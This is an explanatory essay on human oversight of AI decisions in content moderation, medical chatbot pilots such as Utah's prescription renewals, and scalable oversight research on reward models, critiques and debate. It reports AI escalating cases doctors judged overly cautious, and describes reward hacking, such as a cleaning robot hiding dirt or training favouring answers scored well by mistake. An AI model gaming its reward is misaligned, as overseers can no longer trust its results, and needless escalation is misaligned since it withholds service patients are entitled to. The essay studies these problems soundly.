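TikTok reverses 46% of the decisions that users complain about, but that doesn't mean 46% of its decisions are wrong. Most users never complain, and those who do are more likely to have a good case.

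Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 400 of them by mistake. If 40% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed complain, along with 2% of the others, the platform receives 352 complaints. A perfect reviewer restores 160 of the posts, a reversal rate of 45%. If the complaint form were harder to find and only 10% of the wrongly treated users complained, the reversal rate would fall to 17%, even though the error rate for removals would still be 4%.

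The reversal rate also depends on who decides the complaints and how many get decided. A model that reviews its own decisions may repeat its mistakes and reverse very few. At X, about three in four complaints never reach a decision, so the 6% of complaints that succeed are about a quarter of those decided. People rarely complain when a platform wrongly leaves their own post up, so violations that stay up hardly affect the rate.

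Complaints can still provide a rough check on a platform's claims. Instagram reversed about 565,000 decisions a month, equal to roughly 6% of the actions it took on its own initiative, but its stated precision implies that only 3% of automated detections were wrong. The two figures don't cover exactly the same decisions, and some reversals may be mistakes. But the gap still needs explaining, because many wrongly treated users presumably never complained.

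### Complaints that software can't decide alone

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The Act therefore lets software make the first decision but requires human involvement if the user complains.

The eight platforms receive about 5.3 million complaints a month from users in the EU. At two minutes each, human review would take 176,000 hours a month, the work of about 1,100 full-time staff. At ten minutes each, it would take about 5,500 staff. That is expensive, but complaints amount to only about 4% of the actions the platforms report taking on their own initiative. In effect, users choose which decisions to escalate, and they often know something the software doesn't, such as that the post was a joke.

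The rule is less clear about how much review it guarantees. "Supervision" could mean that a person reads each complaint, or that a person confirms a recommendation from software in a few seconds. Instagram handles roughly 46,000 complaints a day and decides half of them within about 12 minutes. Either well-staffed teams or software with a person clicking to confirm could do that. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that the reports don't show which Instagram uses.

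Users who lose a dispute with a platform can go to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe accepts cases about removed posts, suspended accounts and harmful posts left up on six platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Cases about posts left up matter because complaints from the posts' authors can't reveal these mistakes.

Human handling can slow responses to reports of illegal content. YouTube processes 57% of these reports automatically, and its median response time rounds to zero hours. LinkedIn uses no automation for them and takes 416 hours, or more than 17 days. This comparison overstates the speed advantage of automation, since most of the reports to YouTube concern copyright, which a program can often check by matching files. Staffing probably matters too, because Facebook also uses no automation for these reports but takes 15 hours.

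### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's human reviewers away from their offices. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), the company chose to let software remove more videos and accept more mistakes rather than leave more harmful videos online. It removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, about twice as many as in the previous quarter.

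The figures below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
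| Removals for violent extremism | 260,000 | 921,000 |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but twice as many of the appeals succeeded in the later one. An increase in wrongful removals is a more likely explanation than easier appeals, which might also have raised the share of removals that users appealed. YouTube itself said it was removing more harmless videos in some areas.

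The size of the increase is unknown. YouTube restored about 120,000 more videos than in the previous quarter, equal to roughly 2% of the additional removals. Very few users appealed, so the true share of mistakes among those removals could have been much higher.

When YouTube lost its reviewers in 2020, it also deliberately made its software quicker to remove doubtful videos, and the pandemic changed what people uploaded and watched. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of replacing people with software. The software was also much weaker than today's language models, so the error rates are out of date.

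Search Engine Journal reported that the company soon brought human moderators back to vet potentially harmful videos. The industry's wider shift to automation lasted, however. EFF, a digital rights organisation, had asked for the emergency measures to be temporary, but its *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) describes automated moderation as a permanent feature of online platforms.

Appeals can miss many mistakes. In the same period, Facebook acted on 8.7 million posts as supposed terrorist content and later restored 533,000 of them, or 6%, without any appeal from a user. EFF warns that automated removals of this kind often include evidence of war crimes. Such a post may be restored too late for an investigator who needed it, and its author may be unable to appeal.

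### What the Oversight Board accepts

The Oversight Board accepts that automation is essential for finding violations among so many posts, and it does not ask for a return to human review. It objects to enforcement that relies solely on software that interprets context poorly, and its cases show several ways such enforcement fails.

In Colombia, a human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of prohibited images, and software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% succeeded, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. A 98% reversal rate for a single image is a clear sign of a fault, although reversal rates can't measure the platform's overall error rate. An automatic suspension rule could have stopped the removals after the first few dozen successful appeals.

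After the attacks of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove posts from Israel and Gaza. The change caught more violations but also removed many posts that broke no rule. In one case, software removed a video of a strike on Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. A threshold that works in ordinary weeks may fail in a crisis, when the number of posts rises and mistakes are more serious.

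Software can also miss a threat. Meta left up a Polish post that used a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag to encourage suicide. The meaning depended on a pun, which the automated systems didn't recognise.

Most of the Board's remedies give reviewers better information. At its suggestion, Meta let users explain their posts when they appealed. In February 2024, more than seven million people appealed against removals under the hate speech rules, and eight in ten used this option. A third of those said they had been joking, and a fifth said they had wanted to raise awareness.

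The Oversight Board's co-chairs were cautiously positive about Meta's 2026 plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say it could improve accuracy, explanations to users and moderation in less common languages. They also ask for regular audits, independent oversight and publication of Meta's test results. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study of these systems, for which Meta has given the Board early, confidential access. The Board is asking for advice on when the models should pass cases to people and how outsiders could audit them.

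### What other services can copy

Retrospective review suits most moderation decisions because a platform can restore a post with one click. Platforms also make enough errors to measure. A platform that makes a million decisions a day can recheck 3,000 of them and get a useful estimate of its error rate the same day, while a clinic with 30 cases a day would need more than three months to collect that many.

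User complaints are probably the most useful feature of content moderation for other AI services to copy. Someone who loses a post usually notices, knows what it meant and has a reason to object, so complaints give the platform a well-targeted way to select cases for human review with almost no extra work. A rejected loan applicant is in a similar position. But a patient whose chatbot has renewed a dangerous drug sees no reason to complain until they fall ill, because the renewal looks like good service. Complaints can reveal errors that deny people something they wanted, but they are poor at catching errors that users welcome or never notice.

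Even in content moderation, reversing a decision may not undo the harm. A post about tomorrow's protest is of little use if it comes back after 104 hours, the median on X. A business whose account disappears for a month may not get its customers back.

A missed threat is even harder to repair, since removing it later can't undo what the victim has read or what a reader has done. Removal may also take days. Snapchat takes a median of 91 hours to act on reports of non-consensual deepfakes. People may not report threats if the process is too difficult, and in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content.

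Moderation in less common languages suffers from several of these problems at once. Facebook and Instagram together list 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish, but only two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest have none who speak Danish. Meta says its new models work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, which could greatly improve moderation for users whom human review has served badly.

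Checking whether it is an improvement requires people who speak those languages. Malta has about 0.1% of the EU's population, so a random sample of 10,000 decisions from across the EU might include a dozen from Malta. Even if all twelve were correct, the error rate in Malta could be more than 20%. To get a better estimate, a platform would have to sample Maltese posts separately and hire more people to read them. The same applies to any service with a small group of unusual users, such as patients with a rare disease.

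## What has telehealth shown?

A medical company usually has less freedom than a social media platform, which can remove a post and restore it later. American state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, so a company that wants an AI to treat patients must involve a doctor or persuade regulators to waive the rules. Arrangements so far range from clinicians reading every message to a plan for doctors to read one in every ten or twenty prescription renewals.

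### Clinicians who read every reply

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service where members can ask doctors medical questions. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée et al., 2024) describes a three-week experiment with 926 cases, in which Alan offered some patients a chatbot called Mo. A doctor had to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Patients were slightly more satisfied with Mo than with the usual service (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5), and doctors rated 95% of Mo's 298 complete conversations good or excellent.

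The deadline limits how long a bad answer can go uncorrected, which matters to someone deciding whether to go to hospital. But Mo can therefore open only when doctors are on duty. A doctor who rates a reply also has to read the patient's question, as do doctors who receive AI drafts of their messages. The experiment is good evidence that patients like such a service, but it only weakly supports the claim that it saves doctors' time.

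Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot, had a similar level of supervision in its first trial. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. Among users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by about half, a much larger drop than on the waiting list. Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 28 times, 15 for safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice.

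Participants used Therabot for more than six hours each on average, and staff intervened about once every 23 hours of conversation. That is a lot of reading for each intervention, but a random 5% sample would probably have included only one or two of the 28 interventions. A trigger for suicidal language might have found many of the safety cases, but it would have helped less with the 13 bad replies, which Therabot presumably couldn't recognize as bad.

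The trial therefore shows that a closely watched chatbot did better than no treatment for a month, but it provides no evidence about how the same chatbot would do with nobody watching.

### The AI takes the history and a doctor gives the advice

Google's AMIE is an experimental AI that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version called g-AMIE that is not allowed to give patients individual advice. It asks about symptoms until it can list possible diagnoses, asks more questions to tell them apart, and summarises the conversation so the patient can correct any mistakes. A separate program checks each reply and removes any advice. g-AMIE then writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor can edit both, approve the message or arrange a follow-up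 consultation.

This applies hold for approval only to the part of the consultation that could do the most harm. The patient can talk to the AI at any hour, and the doctor can read the note whenever it suits them.

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Two groups of clinicians also took histories under the same ban on giving advice. One group was primary care doctors with less than five years of independent practice, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes from g-AMIE and both groups. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's interviews, notes, diagnoses and plans above those of both groups.

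The reviewing doctors accepted g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios (93.3%). Reviewing took them about 40% less time than a full consultation by text took doctors in an earlier study. In 13 of the 60 scenarios (21.7%), their edits made the diagnosis worse.

Saving 40% of the doctor's time is useful, but the doctor still limits how many patients the service can see. If a text consultation takes ten minutes and a review takes six, a doctor can handle 80 patients in an eight-hour day instead of 48. A service that wants ten times as many patients still needs six times as many doctors.

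The 40% figure also comes from comparing two separate studies. The clinicians had to take a history without saying what they thought, which doctors don't normally do, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of interview.

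The ban on advice creates a problem in emergencies. It covers referrals as well as diagnoses, so the service needs another rule to get a patient who describes a heart attack to hospital before a doctor opens the file. One of the example notes in the study failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care.

AMIE has since talked to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with it before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Supervisors watched every chat live and never had to stop one. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops is probably below 3%, which is encouraging but could still mean many dangerous conversations in a large service. The study also used more human time than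 ordinary care, because each patient had a live supervisor and then still saw a doctor.

### What Utah's agreement requires

Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah are the boldest of these experiments, because the plan is to let the AI act without a doctor's approval. Reports disagree about whether doctors must first approve 250 renewals in total or 250 for each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors would sample 10% of cases in the second phase.

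The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025 settles most of this. It has three phases:

- for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy;
- for the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards;
- from then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

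In the second phase, everything is reviewed retrospectively, and sampling begins only in the third. The threshold for entering the second phase was originally 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines moves separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The state still has to approve each move.

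The change makes the first phase much longer. The list of renewable drugs has at least nine classes, such as heart, women's health and mental health drugs. If each class counts as a group, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves on. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites records obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project that show 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. At that rate of completion, 2,250 prescriptions would take almost three years, which is the longest the state can let a pilot run. Common drugs, such as those for blood pressure, would move on much sooner.

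### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months, when a doctor reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

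Out of 100 cases, that works out roughly as follows.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought it right | 19 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is inflated, because only the renewals that the first doctor questioned got a second opinion. If doctors are evenly split about a renewal, one doctor has a 50% chance of approving it, but the chance that at least one of two approves it is 75%. A fairer test would also include second opinions on some of the renewals that the first doctor approved, and count the objections.

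For newer pilots, in which an AI also starts treatment, the state requires doctors and the AI to agree at least 95% of the time before any prescription goes out unreviewed. Doctronic's results would meet that requirement using the 97% figure but not the 91% figure, so the choice of figure could decide whether a pilot can start sending out prescriptions without review.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, offers a better argument for the system. It reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, many of the disagreements are differences of opinion between doctors, and no system could please every doctor. The state also found that most disagreements carried mild risks.

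But agreement can't reveal errors that the doctor and the AI share, and the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the national pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their kidney test results, blood pressure or recent hospital notes. If a patient's kidneys have started to fail and nobody has told the patient, the chatbot and the reviewer will both approve the renewal.

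### How much doctor time would Utah save?

If the AI sent renewals on its own, doctors would still handle the 28 escalated cases in every hundred. Reviewing 5–10% of the renewals would add four to seven more. The total of 32 to 35 is about a third of the cases they see in the first phase, so the same doctors could cover roughly three times as many patients, compared with 1.7 times for g-AMIE.

The records for January to September suggest a smaller gain, since the AI completed only about a quarter of requests. The 72% probably covers only cases in which the AI made a recommendation. Other patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a drug that wasn't on the list or given up halfway. Most of them presumably still needed someone to renew their prescription.

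Eliminating the nine needless escalations would help, as long as the 19 justified ones remain. The company has a financial reason to escalate less. Medical Economics reports that a patient whom the AI doesn't clear gets a free video visit, which normally costs $39, while a renewal brings in $4. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but a company that pays for the doctor surely does gain something. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet on reducing over-caution: "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

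### What 250 reviews can prove

Even if doctors found nothing wrong in 250 renewals, they could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below about 1.2%. A service with 10,000 renewals a month could still issue up to 120 bad ones. If the next 1,000 were also clean, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 24 a month.

At the rate seen in the actual reviews during the first five months, seven or eight of every 250 recommended renewals would get neither doctor's approval. In most of these cases the doctors would be asking for more information, not catching a dangerous mistake, but a company still can't count all 250 renewals as successes.

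Counting each group of medicines separately is an improvement. If blood thinners make up 4% of renewals, the original rule would have let the AI start renewing them on its own after doctors had checked about ten. Ten checks without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. With 250 checks of blood thinners, the upper limit for that group is also 1.2%.

The state has also asked for fixed rules for some riskier drugs. Before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI should ask about unusual bruising, black stools, other signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" sends the patient to a doctor. The first renewal should cover only 30 days, with a doctor's visit at about day 90. A patient with a bleeding ulcer might well mention black stools without knowing what they mean, so asking about them could catch the case that worried the head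 of the medical board. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

### The medical board wants it stopped

In April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. They objected on medical grounds that a renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. They wrote that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years."

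The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Because the doctor's approval protects patients only in the first phase, it is a good reason to let that phase continue but not a good reason to start the second. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement between doctors and the AI does not establish that the AI is safe alone. It opposed unsupervised renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It wants to know, for example, whether the AI misses significant problems or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

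Another objection is that AI renewals can cause patients to miss other care. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Even if the renewal is correct, a patient can miss the blood test that would have found their diabetes. Doctronic adds the renewal to the national pharmacy database but doesn't alert the patient's own doctor, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The state now limits this risk by capping the number of renewals before a visit.

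The board's concern is strongest for patients who would otherwise have had that conversation. According to the state's memorandum, ordinary renewals often go through a queue, where a doctor covering for a colleague approves them without looking closely at recent tests. The memorandum also says that precise national data are lacking. If its description is right, many patients already get renewals without a careful review, so they would not be losing one.

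### Patients who lie

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that outside security testers had found the system might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevented the AI from supplying controlled drugs such as opioids.

A hard stop is a sensible defence because nothing a user says can add a drug to the list. But the office's reassurance about typical users addresses only part of the problem. A patient may hide a side effect to avoid a doctor's visit, which isn't a technical attack, and no hard stop prevents it.

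### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in its first phase, but its executives expected to move to automatic renewals soon. The original agreement ran until October 2026, and the state would have to make a new decision for the service to continue after that. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available. It also repeated the claim of 97% agreement and no harm to patients, noting that these figures came from the company.

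Utah responded to several criticisms by starting an independent evaluation and asking Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. Meanwhile, the programme has expanded to new uses, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

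The state has stricter requirements for pilots that start new treatments than it had for Doctronic. At first, two doctors must independently approve every prescription. Later, doctors review prescriptions weekly after they go out. In the final stage, they check at least 10% a month, plus every case in which a patient was harmed. A severe incident suspends automatic prescribing and brings back full review. Having two doctors review each prescription is expensive, but it avoids the flaw in Doctronic's 97% figure.

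Utah has waived some of its own rules for named companies and limited periods, but this doesn't give an AI a medical licence, and every renewal still carries a doctor's name. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed formal licences for medical AI. Utah is considering several models, including one in which an AI would complete a "digital residency" under state supervision, much as a new doctor does. Until a state adopts such a licence or a similar model, full review remains the legal default for prescribing, regardless of the break-even error rate.

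### Emergencies that nobody flags

Most of these designs rely on the AI to recognise when a case needs a person, and evidence from general health chatbots gives reason for caution. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It recommended too little urgency for 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases of a dangerous diabetes complication it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. Its crisis messages for suicidal users were also inconsistent, appearing more often when the user described no specific method than when they described one.

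If an AI flags only half of the emergencies, even a perfect doctor who sees every flagged case can help only half of those patients, and hiring more doctors doesn't change that. A monthly sample might reveal the problem, but too late to help the patients in it.

The 52% figure may be too pessimistic. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) tested five other models on some of the same cases. Several did badly when they had to pick one of four lettered answers, but gave the right advice when they could answer in their own words. Newer models are probably better still.

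Real patients create the opposite problem, because they don't describe their symptoms the way a textbook does. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act out. On their own, the AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models identified one in less than 35% of cases and chose the right course of action less than 45% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored good advice. The models were from 2024, but a better model would still be limited when patients don't mention their symptoms.

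Prescription renewals are safer in this respect because the patients have stable conditions and the AI works through a set list of questions. A chatbot that asks everyone about chest pain, and hands the case to a person whenever the answer is yes, doesn't have to judge whether the pain sounds serious, but it raises more false alarms.

### Doctor time, waiting and risk

The table compares the designs. For Utah, it assumes that the results of the first five months continue.

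| Design | Doctor's or clinician's work | Patient's wait | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo | Rate every reply within 15 minutes | None | Harm before the doctor's rating, errors the doctor misses |
| Therabot trial | Read every reply | None | Harm before someone reads it |
| g-AMIE | About 60% of a consultation, for every patient | Until a doctor signs off | Emergencies in the queue, harmful edits |
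| Utah, first phase | Every case | Until a doctor approves | Facts missing from the file |
| Utah, second phase | Every case | None if the AI approves | All bad renewals, until the review |
| Utah, third phase | About a third of cases | None if the AI approves | Bad renewals outside the 5–10% sample |

Utah's second phase saves time for patients but not for doctors. Its main use is to gather evidence for the third phase, the only design in the table that would free most of the doctors' time. The second phase can still protect patients if reviewers work quickly. A doctor who finds a bad renewal the same afternoon can often stop it at the pharmacy, but after two weeks the patient may already have taken 14 pills.

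### Better than which doctor?

A careful doctor with the full record, a recent blood test and twenty minutes to spare would probably make better decisions than Doctronic's chatbot, but many patients don't have a doctor like that. By one estimate in the state's memorandum, 22% of adults in Utah lack a primary care provider, and a first appointment can take weeks or months.

Suppose 1,000 people run out of a medicine. The chatbot wrongly renews 12 prescriptions, and a doctor would have wrongly renewed four. If waiting for the doctor would make 50 people miss several weeks of treatment, the chatbot does less harm overall unless a wrong renewal is more than about six times as bad as a gap in treatment. If everyone can see a doctor within two days and nobody misses a dose, the chatbot only adds eight errors. So an error rate that is acceptable in a remote county can be too high for a patient whose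 doctor answers messages.

The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed. The estimate is a weak argument for this service because it includes people who forget their pills, dislike the side effects or can't afford them. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles such as cost and a lack of refills, and faster renewals remove only some of those obstacles.

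Pharmacists in Utah can also supply an emergency refill of most non-controlled drugs without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. These refills make gaps in treatment less likely, which weakens the case for instant renewal by AI. The state cites them to argue that renewals on limited information are already normal. The best reply, also in the memorandum, is that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness and that a pharmacist may know the customer.

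If the chatbot renewed every prescription for 30 days instead of 90 and a doctor reviewed each renewal within that month, no patient would have to wait, and a mistake the doctor caught would last a month at most. Doctors would still have to read every file, but they could do it when they had time.

Nobody yet knows how many gaps in treatment the service prevents. The state plans to measure most of the benefits in later phases, once it has more evidence of safety. It could hardly have measured the value of an instant renewal in the first phase anyway, because every patient still had to wait for a doctor.

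## Can AI assistance let people oversee more than they could check alone?

A clinician who signs off on an AI's work usually has to find its mistakes alone. A second AI could help by pointing out a suspicious dose, arguing against a diagnosis or picking out the files that most need a doctor's review. Such help is a form of *scalable oversight*, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI work that is too plentiful or difficult to check unaided.

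*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot should leave the office in a state that would please its user if they inspected it closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every practice run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns only from visible dirt may start hiding it under the rug.

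That user could judge any one result properly, given enough time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on work that is hard to judge. It defines the problem as supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's early experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone.

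People need different help with large volumes of work than with difficult work. A moderator with a million easy posts needs to read fewer of them, while a doctor with one baffling scan needs help interpreting it. Most research has dealt with difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The experiments therefore provide more evidence on whether help improves people's judgment than on how much time it saves them.

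### Stretching a few human judgements

Suppose an AI in training receives human feedback on only 10% of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. One solution that Amodei and colleagues describe is to train a second model to predict the missing feedback. Developers of chatbots use such a *reward model* in roughly this way:

1. The AI writes several answers to each of many questions, and people choose the ones they prefer.
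2. The developers train the reward model to predict those choices.
3. The reward model scores new answers that nobody has read, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. People judge some of the newer answers, and the developers update the reward model.

Comparing 50,000 pairs of answers at a minute each takes people about 830 hours. A reward model trained on those comparisons can then score ten million answers, which would take people almost 170,000 hours at the same pace.

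A company that uses AI labels to estimate its error rate can correct for the labels' mistakes with a small sample checked by humans. Training a model on AI scores is harder because the model's outputs change in response to the scores. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of answers correctly but gives the other 1%, all of them bad, higher scores than any good answer. It would look about 99% accurate in a random sample, but a system that writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score would pick a bad one 63% of the time.

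Training has a similar effect, because it favours whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake, a problem known as *reward hacking*. New human judgements help most when they cover the AI's current answers, since its old ones may not contain the tricks it has since learned. Amodei and colleagues also suggest letting the AI request feedback on the attempts it would learn most from.

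More feedback doesn't help if people cannot recognise a bad answer even after studying it. Training on their judgements then rewards answers that merely look right. Critiques, debate and task decomposition are meant to improve those judgements.

### An AI that looks for mistakes

In the simplest of these methods, a second AI writes down what is wrong with the first AI's output, and a person checks the objections. For example, confirming that a contract's termination clause contradicts its schedule is much quicker than reading the whole contract to find a contradiction.

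In the running example, full review takes 65 minutes per case, including time lost to escaped errors, and a person working alone takes 64. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones. The person reviews only the outputs with an objection, spends ten minutes on each and always recognises a valid objection. The average falls to about 13 minutes per case. If the critic objects to 40% of the correct outputs, the average rises only to 15 minutes. If it instead catches only half of the errors, the average rises to 52. Missed errors therefore add far more time than false objections, at least while the reviewer keeps taking objections seriously.

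Studies from 2022 and 2024 found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics also invented some flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested more closely when critiques help. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution. In some runs, an equally strong critic then agreed or disagreed. A weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct.

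In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

The pairings that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the tests used only problems whose answers a computer could verify. Still, a company can test for both conditions before it pays for a critic.

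An AI critique can also make human reviewers' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial of four people can't establish much, and they may have agreed more closely because the critique gave them better information. But if the critique misses a fatal flaw, all four may miss it too, and paying for four reviewers then adds little protection.

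### Two AIs argue and a person decides

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a human judge picks a winner. Developers can train the AIs on the judge's verdicts. Proponents hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws. The judge no longer has to find the evidence but still has to decide which side is right.

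In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took only a few minutes to read.

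Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. When groups of people judged a debate by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but each verdict took several people's time.

These results are good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time does little better than chance, so debate isn't a reliable check on an individual output. Such a judge could still be useful in training, which combines many verdicts, as long as the mistakes are random. If judges consistently fall for the same kind of argument, training will teach the AIs to use it.

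Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. So a company that replaces the human judge with a cheaper model can't assume it will get the same benefit.

An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar contrast between debate and a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views about COVID-19, debate raised accuracy on factual claims from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single AI adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Such comparisons can overstate debate's advantage, because researchers often make the adviser argue for a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues let their AIs argue for what they judged correct, and found no measurable benefit from further rounds of argument after a single critique. For checking finished work,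 a critique may therefore provide most of the benefit of a debate with less effort.

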